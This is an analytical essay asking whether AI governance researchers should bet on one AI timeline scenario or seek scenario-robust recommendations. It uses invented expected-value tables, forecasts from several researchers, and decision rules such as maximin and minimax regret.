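# Is scenario-robust AI governance research worth less than betting on one scenario?

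## The charge against scenario-robust research, and what it assumes

AI governance research is the study of the laws, norms, company practices and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet, so researchers have to assume something about when those systems will arrive and what the world will be like then. Suppose a researcher is choosing her next project in late 2026. She could write an emergency plan for a government that learns, perhaps within the year, that one company's AI is doing the company's research faster than anyone outside can follow. She could start the slow work of building institutions, such as a new inspectorate and a training route for its staff, which would pay off in the 2030s. She could list measures that would do some good whichever scenario occurs. Or she could write a plan with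 branches, so that officials know what to do if progress speeds up or stalls, and which evidence should move them from one branch to the other.

Some people in AI governance look for recommendations that hold whatever happens. Critics argue that such recommendations turn out bland, and that a researcher would achieve more on average by picking one scenario and working as if it were going to happen.

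### Dates, speeds and scenarios

In this debate, a *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated threshold. People usually quote a single year, but a timeline is properly a probability distribution over years. The thresholds vary. In *Broad Timelines*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a point of civilisational change. Examples include AI being able to take over from humanity if its goals diverged from ours, having made half of all people permanently unemployable, or having doubled the rate of technological progress. He chose that point because the upheaval would probably disrupt any plan that matured after it.

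*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last months and a slow one years or decades. An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins once AI systems do the work of AI research, and most people who expect a fast takeoff expect it to happen this way. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts that this feedback loop will begin within two to ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts the time between AI being able to handle 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI clearly outthinking the greatest human experts in 90% of fields. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, a 50% chance that it takes less than four years and a 75% chance that it takes less than ten.

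Informed forecasters disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038. These dates differ partly because the forecasts use different thresholds.

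Each forecaster's own uncertainty is as wide as the disagreement between them. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, and Ord's from three years to a hundred. By Ord's reading, Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance that the threshold falls in the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Someone who shared that distribution and staked all her work on the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

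A *scenario* here is one specified combination of timeline, takeoff speed and political setting. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, sets out five, spread over three trajectories in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. The five also differ in who controls the best models, how widely firms adopt them, how many workers lose their jobs and how far states cooperate. Departments can test a policy against all five and, in the Office's words, "identify robust actions". The Office left the likelihood of each scenario out of scope, which makes sense for a stress test. But the charge against robust research is a claim about expected value, which nobody can compute from five futures without probabilities.

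*Scenario-robust research* is research that should keep its value across many scenarios. *Scenario-specific research*, or a *bet*, rests on one scenario and loses much of its value if that scenario does not occur. The researcher's emergency plan and institution-building programme are both bets, on opposite futures. Most arguments for betting come from people who expect AI early, but the same logic can support a bet on a later date. A *conditional plan* covers several scenarios, with a response for each and an observation that should trigger it. A *common-denominator recommendation* is advice kept because it is acceptable in every scenario considered, or to every author involved. The list of measures that are good in any case is made up of such recommendations. The conditional plan is also an attempt at robustness, but each of its branches can be as specific as any bet, so a complaint about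 blandness does not necessarily apply to it.

### Four claims in one

The closest thing to a published statement of the charge comes from Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who had been giving robust advice himself. In *Import AI 405*, published that March, he listed four things he had pushed for: third-party measurement and evaluation of AI, government monitoring of the economy for AI-driven change, investment in chip factories and electricity generation, and better security at the leading AI developers. He called these "no regret" actions, useful whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He then asked whether they would be enough if it came at the end of 2026 or in 2027, a window that is now opening, and answered "almost certainly not".

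Clark stopped at the worry. Spelled out as an argument, the charge has four parts:

1. Advice that must hold in every scenario becomes generic.
2. Generic advice is worth little.
3. A bet on one premise has higher expected value, that is, a higher value averaged over all scenarios in proportion to their probability.
4. Therefore individual researchers should bet.

Any one of these can be false while the others stand.

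There is a decent prior case that scenario-robust research tends to produce bland recommendations. The 2023 literature review *Advanced AI Governance* classes timelines and development trajectories among the field's "strategic parameters", features of the world that determine which interventions are appropriate or viable at all. If that is right, few interventions will suit every scenario, and those few may be the vague ones. For example, *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, works through five scenarios, from a new AI winter (a collapse in progress and investment) to an intelligence explosion. Its recommendations for governments include deeper technical expertise, more agile policy processes and better foresight, which someone could recommend without having thought about an intelligence explosion.

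In his essay, Clark also listed the actions he would regret if his dates were wrong, and two subjects appear on both this list and his list of "no regret" actions. He counts deeper investment in securing AI developers as "no regret", but he would regret security so heavy that working in the laboratory becomes miserable. Similarly, he treats building up an ecosystem of third-party testing as safe to recommend, but making such testing a legal condition of release as risky. If this is typical, robust advice will tend to get the direction right but leave open how far to go, which is often what officials are arguing about.

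Generic advice of this sort can still be valuable. Clark's complaint was that his four measures would be insufficient under short timelines, but an insufficient measure can still be the most useful one available. The value of generic advice depends largely on what its readers are already doing. Advice to build the capacity to evaluate AI systems is very useful to a government that has no one able to do it, but a government that already has a testing institute learns nothing from it.

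The claim about expected value depends on three quantities: the probability of the scenario; *leverage*, meaning how much a given effort would achieve if that scenario occurred; and *transfer*, the share of a project's value that remains if it does not. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor separate probability from leverage in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which questions the usual presumption that short timelines offer more leverage. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should aim at short timelines, partly because such work transfers "pretty well" to longer ones, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones. This is a good argument for the emergency plan, but it slightly weakens the charge against scenario-robust research. A project that keeps more of its value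 when its scenario does not occur is less of a bet on that scenario, and a short-timelines project with very high transfer is itself scenario-robust research.

Any conclusion about what individuals should do needs a further premise. Even if a bet on fast takeoff has the highest expected value for the next person who enters the field, it may not for the hundredth, since the other ninety-nine may already have written the emergency plan. The same bet also won't suit everyone at the outset. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that people in leading AI companies and key government posts should attend more to very short timelines and high-school students to longer ones, even if their forecasts are identical. On that view, most people may well be right to specialise, but they can't choose a specialty from a forecast alone.

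### Two routes to generic advice

Advice can lose its content because it had to work in every scenario or because every author had to accept it. The results look alike, so examples need care. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) has five authors from both sides of the widest divide in the field. Some expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with superintelligence and Dyson swarms (vast arrays of solar collectors around the sun) among the possibilities. The others expect gradual, year-on-year improvement of the kind that earlier technologies brought. Each recommendation had to be acceptable to all five, which is a test of agreement between people. A recommendation might fail that test because one author finds its premise silly, even if it would work well in the future each author expects. Narayanan and Kapoor,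 who hold the gradual view, devote a section of their guide to AI as Normal Technology to the difficulty of finding a middle ground with *AI 2027*.

*AI 2027* deliberately took the opposite course. A team member explained in the *Broad Timelines* discussion that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than an amalgam, since "giving a single person final say seems better than design by committee". But a sharply specified premise can go out of date before publication. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 when the draft was nearly final, and the scenario kept its original year because changing it would have required a lot of rewriting.

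So a bland consensus statement is weak evidence against scenario-robust research itself. A committee can make a report vague even when it covers only one scenario, and an author working alone can test her advice against five scenarios without compromising with anyone.

Some advice is also empty before either process affects it. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, recommends testing a proposal by writing down one plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, then repeatedly asking what happens next and whether any actor has an incentive to subvert the proposal. Proposals that only appeal to good values fail at once. The group's example is a call for "democratic, multinational" development of AI from someone with no further idea of what that would involve. The exercise also changed the group's own plans. While writing a story in which the United States and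 China agree to pause development, its members noticed that the agreement would need verification technology that did not exist, so they revised an earlier chapter to include a crash programme to develop it. Working through one future in detail gave them a quite specific recommendation, which may also hold in many other futures.

### When the scenario fails

A research paper and an enacted policy can rest on the same scenario and carry very different risks. If the fast takeoff does not come, a paper proposing an emergency plan has mostly just wasted some months of its author's work. A government or company that acts on the same mistaken premise can do harm, as Clark's list of regrettable actions shows. Extreme security would slow technological progress for years, and laboratories might later abandon it as too onerous, ending up with less protection than a moderate rule would have given them.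 Mandatory testing before release would add friction to development and could provoke a backlash, of which Clark saw a preview in the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. A strong preference for robustness therefore makes more sense for a statute than for a working paper, and people who defend robust research sometimes rely on reasons that apply to statutes.

Papers carry risks too. Clark's other example of a regrettable action is loud publicity for a specific misuse of AI, which can make the speaker look alarmist if the misuse does not happen, and can give ideas to people who might attempt it. Ord expects that once 2027 passes, some people will dismiss the whole position behind *AI 2027* because so many media outlets reported an illustrative scenario as a sharp prediction. The AI Futures Project warns that a writer who has imagined one future in great detail is likely to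 overrate its probability. It recommends proposing policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds, and writing several scenarios with different starting conditions. So even the field's strongest advocates of concrete scenarios want government policy to be robust.

### Whose job robustness is

The discussion so far has treated robustness as a property of one researcher's work, but it could equally be a property of the field. If ten researchers each bet on a different scenario, their plans together cover ten scenarios, though each plan covers only one. A field's *portfolio* is the way its people and money are spread across projects and scenarios, and much of the disagreement is about whether to demand robustness of each researcher's work or of the portfolio.

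Some want each piece of work to be robust across scenarios. AI:FAR, a Cambridge research programme, opens its *Recommendations* with the aim of finding actions that are "robustly beneficial" across a range of possible futures. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that strategists should evaluate each strategy across several futures because neither AI expertise nor forecasting yields reliable predictions. Others would give the job to specialists. The *Project proposal scenario analysis group for AI safety*, which began as an idea for a team at the think tank Rethink Priorities, would have one group study possible changes in the strategic landscape and advise everyone else. It argues that this work is a public good, which nobody has enough reason to supply alone.

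Ord gives most weight to the portfolio. He thinks the world does too little to prepare for early transformative AI, but that the professionals already working on the problem may have moved from hedging to betting on it. The forum commenter who favours short timelines disagrees and would direct most of the field's talent to that scenario. Delaney wants people to specialise according to their position. Others want researchers to pay less attention to dates altogether. The forum post *Enough about AI timelines* partly criticises people who treat a median forecast as a deadline and drop a project that might peak in 2029 for a quicker, worse one.

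The portfolio view depends on how current work is spread across timelines, which nobody seems to know. Ord says it is hard to know the full range of work under way, so he is unsure whether the field is over-betting on early dates. Delaney says it would be interesting to see a count of current effort by timeline. Until someone makes that count, a researcher who wants her project to balance everyone else's has to guess what they are doing.

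## Expected value: when one researcher does better by working on a single scenario

The claim that a bet has higher expected value is a claim about an average. To work out a project's expected value, a researcher estimates how much it would achieve in each scenario, multiplies each estimate by the probability of that scenario, and adds up the results:

Expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of scenario 1, v₁ is the project's value if scenario 1 occurs, and so on. The sum covers every scenario, including those the researcher did not have in mind. People who defend a bet tend to quote its value in the scenario it assumes, which appears in only one term. People who defend robust work tend to point out that it does some good in every scenario. That means no term is zero, but it doesn't tell us how large the terms are.

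### Four projects in three scenarios

Suppose the researcher is choosing between an emergency plan, institution-building, a generic list and a conditional plan. She gives a fast takeoff a probability of 0.3, a moderate one 0.4 and a slow one 0.3. The values in the table are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how the arithmetic works.

| Project (invented values) | Fast (0.3) | Middle (0.4) | Slow (0.3) | Expected value |
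|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: emergency plan | 12 | 3 | 1 | 5.1 |
| B: institution-building | 0 | 4 | 9 | 4.3 |
| C: generic list | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| D: conditional plan | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4.7 |

The emergency plan has the highest expected value, at 0.3 × 12 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.1, and the generic list has the lowest. So she should write the emergency plan even though she thinks there is a 70% chance that the fast takeoff won't happen. Critics of robust research have this kind of case in mind, and it doesn't require much confidence in a fast takeoff. If she keeps the odds between the middle and slow scenarios at four to three, the emergency plan beats the generic list whenever the probability of a fast takeoff is above about 9%.

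However, the generic list loses only because the example assigns it a value of 3. For governments that most need it, the list might be worth 6 in every scenario, which would beat all three alternatives. The calculation assumes that generic advice is worth little, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

The ranking of the other three projects is fragile. Three reasonable people could agree on every value in the table and still choose three different projects, because they give the scenarios different probabilities. If she moves 0.05 of probability from the fast scenario to the slow one, institution-building comes first with 4.75, ahead of the emergency plan with 4.55 and the conditional plan with 4.45. Forecasters disagree by far more than 0.05. Someone who gives the middle scenario 0.6 and the others 0.2 each should choose the conditional plan, which scores 4.8 against 4.4 for the emergency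 plan and 4.2 for institution-building.

A project's expected value also depends on whether it can do harm. Suppose officials adopt the emergency plan, the takeoff turns out to be slow, and the measures cause a backlash that sets regulation back by years. If the plan is worth −6 instead of 1 in the slow scenario, its expected value falls to 3.0, the same as the generic list's. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has stressed the danger of actions that help in one scenario and do harm in another.

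For a project built around one scenario, the sum has a simpler form:

Expected value = leverage × [p + (1 − p) × transfer]

Here p is the probability of the assumed scenario. The emergency plan has a leverage of 12, its value in a fast takeoff. Its probability-weighted average value in the other two scenarios is about 2.1, so its transfer is about 18%. Institution-building has lower leverage (9) but higher transfer (about 25%). In the version where the emergency plan backfires, its transfer is about −7%.

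A bet on one scenario is worth much more if the work is also useful in other scenarios. If the researcher could raise the emergency plan's transfer from 18% to 40%, perhaps by adding a chapter on slower takeoffs, its expected value would rise to about 7.0. Learning that the probability of a fast takeoff was 0.4 rather than 0.3 would raise it only to about 6.1. Even a researcher who is confident in a fast takeoff should therefore consider how useful her work would be if she were wrong.

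### Why hedging earns a small actor nothing

Investors spread their money because a second million is worth less to them than the first. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the standard reason why this might not apply to someone who invests in order to do good. One person's contribution is tiny next to the rest of the world's philanthropy, so twice as much money from her does roughly twice as much good. The post presents this as a knee-jerk response, and allows that it might fail for an unusual philanthropist who supplies much of a cause's funding.

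The same reasoning applies to how researchers divide their time. Suppose that our researcher spends a share x of her time on the emergency plan and the rest on institution-building, and that half the time produces half the value. Her expected value is then 4.3 + 0.8x. Each hour that she moves to the emergency plan adds the same amount, so her expected value is highest when she spends all her time on it. An even split would give her 6 in the fast scenario, 3.5 in the middle one and 5 in the slow one. These outcomes vary less than those of the emergency plan, but their expected value is 0.4 lower.

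If returns diminish quickly, she should split her time. For example, if a project's value grows with the square root of the time she spends on it, so that four times the work yields only twice the value, she should give about 58% of her time to the emergency plan and the rest to institution-building. The essayist Brian Tomasik argues that for large donors, the best charity for the first dollar may no longer be the best after $100,000, because small organisations can't grow quickly. One researcher with a few thousand working hours is usually far from that point. She may well face increasing returns, since half an emergency plan could be worth much less than half as much as a whole one, which is another reason to concentrate on one project.

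The table's values measure what her work adds to everyone else's, so 12 is too high if good emergency plans already exist. But once she has corrected that figure, she has no further reason to spread her time across scenarios, even if the field has reason to spread its people across them.

Philosophers disagree about whether she may be cautious anyway. Lara Buchak has argued that people can rationally give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, accepts that choosing for others differs importantly from choosing for oneself, and argues that when choosing for others we should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare. He thinks the most persuasive reasons for giving to several charities apply to large grant-makers, not typical individual donors. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues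 instead that a donor can have good reason to divide her money, either to avoid risk or to avoid options whose probabilities are unknown.

But even if the cautious side is right, this does little for the generic list. An even split between the two bets beats it in every scenario, with 6, 3.5 and 5 against 3, 3 and 3. A cautious researcher who can divide her time without much loss should therefore prefer two specific half-projects to one generic one. (The next section takes up rules that look only at the worst case or at regret.)

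Whether she should split her time also depends on what she wants to be cautious about. If she wants to make sure that her own career makes a difference, caution favours splitting it. If she wants to protect the world against its worst outcomes, and those mostly come from a fast takeoff, caution favours spending all her time on the emergency plan. Ord uses "hedging" in this second sense in his essay for Forethought. There, people hedge against early transformative AI by working on short timelines somewhat more than the raw probabilities would warrant, because that is when the world will be least prepared.

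### What doubt about the forecast changes

A researcher who is unsure of the probabilities can still calculate the expected value of betting on one scenario. Suppose she trusts two forecasts equally. The hawkish one gives the fast, middle and slow scenarios probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the sceptical one gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Her own probabilities are then the averages, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which are the ones in the table. The emergency plan is worth 7.3 on the hawkish forecast and 2.9 on the sceptical one, which averages 5.1, the same as before.

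This always happens, because expected value is linear in the probabilities. Replacing a single probability with a distribution that has the same mean leaves every project's expected value unchanged. Her doubts may be a reason to change the mean, but they don't in themselves favour the conditional plan.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defends acting on best estimates against a proposal to hold a range of probabilities and act only when an action looks good across the whole range. He thinks this rule would lower expected value. He also thinks any range wide enough to include all plausible beliefs would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so no one following the rule could ever act. His own estimates include the possibility that his model is wrong, so he would be much less likely to take an action whose potential harm was large compared with its benefit.

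Doubt does matter when she can resolve it. If the researcher could find out which forecast was right before she started, she could choose the better project each time. She would build institutions if the sceptics were right, for 6.1, and write the emergency plan if they were wrong, for 7.3. Her average would rise from 5.1 to 6.7. If the value of a project is proportional to the time she spends on it, she could use almost a quarter of that time to find out and still do at least as well as before. In practice, evidence about the speed of AI progress will keep arriving, and she can switch projects in response. If she started on the emergency plan, learned the answer halfway through, and moved to institution-building if the sceptics were right, she would average 5.9.

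Delaney thinks that the possibility of switching favours starting with short timelines. Someone who prepared for early AI and finds that it is late still has time to make a new plan, while someone who prepared for late AI and finds that it is early does not. He makes an exception for work such as community building, which takes years of sequential effort that nobody can make up at the end. Institution-building is a similar case, since an inspectorate that opens in 2030 will have less experienced staff in 2035 than one that opened in 2027. On balance, Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on short timelines are a bit stronger, and he suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will have arrived. He calls this very simplistic, since in theory people should add up their impact across all timelines.

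Uncertainty about the *values* has a different effect, because the project with the highest noisy estimate will tend to be one that she has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem and worked out how large it can be. In its simplest case, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option will on average be disappointed by 0.85. The *Correction to* the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in some of the simulated figures, but it remained true that the expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. The problem is therefore worst for close calls, and the emergency plan leads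 the conditional plan by only 0.4.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that they call "disciplined skepticism". This usually means pulling each estimate towards what similar projects tend to achieve, and pulling harder on the noisier estimates. Suppose that projects like hers are typically worth about 4, with a variance of 1. Her estimate for the emergency plan has an error variance of 3, because she is guessing how officials would use an untested plan in an unprecedented crisis. Her estimate for the conditional plan has an error variance of 0.5. The adjusted estimates are about 4.3 for the emergency plan and 4.5 for the conditional plan, so the conditional plan ranks higher.

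This may be the best expected-value argument for robustness, but strictly speaking it favours projects whose value is easy to estimate. That would include a well-understood bet on one scenario, and the value of a plan with many branches may be harder to estimate than that of a plan with one.

### An exercise for choosing a year

Ryan Kidd, who advises people entering AI safety research, has turned the calculation into an exercise. He worries that newcomers adopt short timelines, drop everything and start on research that might pay off quickly, without the skills to contribute much to it. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* ("argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that yields the highest value), he suggests that they:

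1. write down how likely they think it is that AGI, or artificial general intelligence, will arrive in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042;
2. write the plan they would follow if they were certain of each year;
3. estimate how far each plan would reduce the probability of catastrophe;
4. work towards the plan with the highest impact after weighting by the likelihood of its year.

Kidd's post treats 2023 as a possible arrival date, so anyone who tries the exercise in late 2026 would need to change the dates. One commenter objected to them at the time. They thought arrival would probably come within five years, so the exercise seemed likely to mislead, and they suggested 2024, 2026 and 2028 instead. Kidd replied that people were free to choose their own years.

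A more basic problem is that the exercise counts each plan's impact only in its own year. In the invented table, it would credit the emergency plan with 3.6 (0.3 × 12), institution-building with 2.7 and the conditional plan, the best for the middle scenario, with 2.0. The emergency plan ranks first, as it does in the full sum, but it would also rank first in the version where it backfires in a slow takeoff, because the −6 never enters the calculation. The full sum puts that version at 3.0, well behind the conditional plan and institution-building. Kidd suggests that people who are risk averse about their impact should blend their plans or choose one that has some impact in all three years. But the sum should include a plan's value in the other years even for people who don't mind risk.

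Several commenters thought that people would get the inputs wrong. One argued that newcomers overestimate how many years of experience they need. A few people had made useful contributions within their first year, though they generally had a background in machine learning, and becoming an expert in something like information security or compute governance can also take less time than people think. Another said that those who choose research careers "drastically underestimate" what they could do under short timelines because they ignore options such as governance and outreach. If these commenters are right, the exercise will tend to send people to do PhDs when they could be useful now. One commenter also noted that being one of 300 researchers seems more useful than being one of 1,500, so people should probably discount their impact in later years as the field grows.

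Others objected to choosing a single plan and sticking to it. One suggested comparing policies instead, such as following one strategy until 2027 and then updating if AGI has not arrived. Another pointed out that a person who is certain of a date has no use for evidence about timelines or about how good she is at the work. The plans from step 2 will therefore leave out activities that would teach her these things, and frequent reviews won't help if following the plan produces no new evidence. A third estimated how long to explore using the mathematical rule of spending 1/e, or about 37%, of the available time exploring before committing. With 15 years left, that comes to five or six years. But the commenter admitted that the answer depends on when exploration began, since counting an earlier software job and a computer science degree left less than a year to explore.

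One commenter thought that cognitive dissonance could make it counterproductive to choose the scenario with the higher expected value. Suppose a researcher would have eight times as much impact if timelines were long, but thinks short timelines are seven times as likely. She should work on long timelines, since 8 is more than 7, but she would then spend her career preparing for something she doesn't expect to happen. The concern is speculative, but the advantage is only one part in seven, so a modest loss of motivation would cancel it.

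### Projects that might finish too late

Ord asks whether a project that takes years, such as a book, is still worth starting. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within those five years. So even if a late book is worth nothing, the project keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected. He had ruled out writing another book because it might come too late, and now thinks he overrated that argument.

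The 80% figure depends on Ord's forecast. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, and on his forecast a five-year book started in 2026 would keep less than half its value. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research and development within five years. That might happen some time before the upheaval Ord has in mind, so on Greenblatt's view the book would keep half its value or a little more. A project that loses half its value is still far from worthless, and people who reject every five-year project because of their timelines are usually making an arithmetic mistake.

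Ord's second factor, which is sometimes larger, is that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so direct work today is worth more. Suppose, for illustration, that this doubles its value. On Ord's forecast, a five-year project would then need to be worth two and a half times as much as an immediate one, before that doubling, to come out ahead. On a forecast that gives it only an even chance of finishing in time, it would need to be worth four times as much. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off would still find it the best about half the time, since the best option is often several times better than the next. He has no data for this, but it is consistent with those thresholds.

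Ord's examples of long projects that paid off are less helpful. He and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, in 2009, and it now has more than 10,000 members. He almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and he is now very glad he wrote it. These examples show that long projects can have enormous returns, but to know the average return we would also have to count the organisations that folded and the books that few people read.

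### What success would be worth

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor add a term usually missing from arguments about leverage. They distinguish two ways of improving the long-term future. The value of making an AI takeover less likely is the reduction in its probability multiplied by how good the future would be without one. The value of improving the futures without a takeover is the size of the improvement multiplied by the probability of avoiding a takeover. People who say that short timelines offer more leverage usually mean that there is more risk to reduce, but averting a takeover is worth less if the future would go badly for some other reason.

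Taylor and MacAskill compared futures in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date, they each estimated four probabilities, conditional on no AI takeover: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling almost everything, that no other catastrophe such as a pandemic or great-power war derails civilisation, that people with good enough values have power, and that society doesn't go wrong in its moral reflection or in bargaining between different values. The product is a rough index of how good the future would be. Taylor's product is 0.21 for 2027 (0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50) and 0.27 for 2035. MacAskill's are 0.044 and 0.068. So averting a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much if automation comes by 2035 rather than 2027 by Taylor's estimates, and 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's.

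Their indexes for 2027 differ almost fivefold, mainly because Taylor puts the chance that people with good enough values will have power at 57% and MacAskill puts it at 16%. They still agree about the ratio, which is mildly reassuring, but their estimates aren't independent, since MacAskill credits Taylor with one of his arguments. Both score 2045 lower than 2035, mostly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. Taylor reports 0.14 for 2045, but her four probabilities multiply to about 0.16, so she slightly overstates the drop.

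By Taylor's numbers, a researcher who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in a 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if she could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 points. By MacAskill's numbers, the threshold is about 1.5 points. The note's ratios don't account for how likely each date is. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the thresholds double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

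MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately would meet the condition, setting aside how likely each scenario is. On short timelines, the field would have too few talented people and more money than it could use, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a hurry. They therefore think funders should aim for closer to 2035. They tentatively recommend that people trying to improve futures without a takeover aim for around 2045, mainly because such futures are more likely on longer timelines.

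They warn readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. They first thought longer timelines would lead to better futures, because short ones seemed so chaotic. After the exercise they found this far from obvious, and they say a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have ranked the short-timelines future first. They consider the concept their main contribution, which seems right. A researcher's estimates of what she could achieve in each scenario will often differ by more than a factor of 1.5, so the ratios should rarely decide her choice by themselves.

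### Whether work on short timelines keeps its value

Greenblatt is also the forum commenter who thinks most people, weighted by the quality of their work, should focus on short timelines. He gives a 25% chance of full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years. He thinks short timelines have more leverage for several reasons besides neglectedness. Less will have changed, so the work is easier to target. The risk is higher, and he thinks most interventions achieve more in riskier worlds. People also think more accurately about concrete, near-term situations than about distant, abstract ones. He adds that work on short timelines usually does little harm if timelines turn out to be long, though researchers should still think about the downsides.

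Greenblatt agrees with MacAskill and Taylor about leverage more than their titles and conclusions suggest. All three think that short timelines offer more risk to reduce, and they send experienced researchers in the same direction. They disagree about the other factor, the value of a future without a takeover, which doesn't appear among Greenblatt's reasons. The counterargument he finds most sympathetic is that much of the work should go into improving futures rather than preventing takeover, and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but says he is very uncertain.

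The claim about transfer is harder to reconcile with Ord. He says that by 2035 there may be different leading AI companies, a different core technology, a very different public mood and a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs imports, and that the US presidency will have changed hands at least once. He concludes that people who take long timelines seriously should be less excited about approaches tailored to today's world. Greenblatt likes short-timelines work partly because it can be tailored in this way. But the more closely a plan fits the present, the faster it will go out of date. An emergency plan that names the officials to call and the companies to inspect would be very useful in 2027 and mostly useless in 2035. A method for checking from outside whether a company's AI is doing the company's research would be less useful at first but would last longer. The researcher can choose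 a level of detail that gives her work high leverage or high transfer, but she'll find it difficult to get both.

Researchers may carry over to other scenarios better than their documents do. MacAskill and Taylor note that direct work aimed at short timelines builds a research community, which could move on to other problems if AI takes longer. They also warn that people who work on short timelines first and plan to catch up later will lose something, because some long-timelines work suffers from delay. And if warnings about early AI discredit the people who gave them, as Ord fears, some short-timelines work would do harm if AI takes longer.

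*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues for transfer in the opposite direction. It claims that research that would take humans decades may still be useful if AI arrives soon, because humans could hand the unfinished work to AI systems to complete. The better people understand the research by then, the better they can direct the AI and judge its output. The argument is about theoretical fields such as decision theory, which have no short-term applications.

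One commenter agreed that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but estimated that short timelines still cut the usefulness of this kind of research by a factor of ten, because time spent on theory is taken from urgent work. Some thought AI systems would take up the research only if someone convinced the leaders of AI companies, who control most of the computing power. Another commenter expected at least one company to keep selling access to nearly the best models, so outside researchers could use them on whatever they liked.

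Some governance research could benefit in this way. An AI could finish drafting a treaty or work through the legal details of a licensing regime, and would do this much better with several years of human thinking to build on. Institution-building would benefit less, because an inspectorate also needs legal authority, trained staff and a record of inspections that companies have come to accept, and those take time however quickly an AI can write.

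## Decision rules for many scenarios: what robustness costs and what it protects

Every calculation so far has needed probabilities. Some analysts think nobody has usable probabilities for a question like the speed of an AI takeoff, a condition they call *deep uncertainty*. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) quotes a standard definition, under which people face deep uncertainty when they can list several plausible possibilities but can't rank them by likelihood, or when they know only that they don't know.

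The case for putting AI in this category rests partly on forecasting records. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, in which the forecasts beat chance only narrowly. It also cites a tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, still disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI after months of debate. This evidence is several years old, and a forecast that narrowly beats chance still contains some information. But it explains why someone might want a rule that doesn't depend on choosing a forecast.

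### Three rules that do without probabilities

The *worst-case rule*, or maximin, is to choose the option whose lowest possible value is highest. Among the four invented projects, that is the generic list, which is worth 3 in every scenario. The conditional plan could be worth as little as 2, the emergency plan 1, and institution-building 0.

The *regret rule*, from the statistician Leonard Savage, compares each option with the best one available in the same scenario. In a fast takeoff, the best project is the emergency plan, at 12, so choosing the conditional plan, at 7, gives a regret of 5. A researcher using the rule works out every project's regret in every scenario and chooses the project whose largest regret is smallest.

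| Project | Lowest value | Regret if fast | Regret if middle | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Institution-building | 0 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Generic list | 3 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Conditional plan | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Under this rule, she should write the conditional plan. The generic list ranks third because its steady value of 3 is far below what she could have achieved in a fast or slow takeoff.

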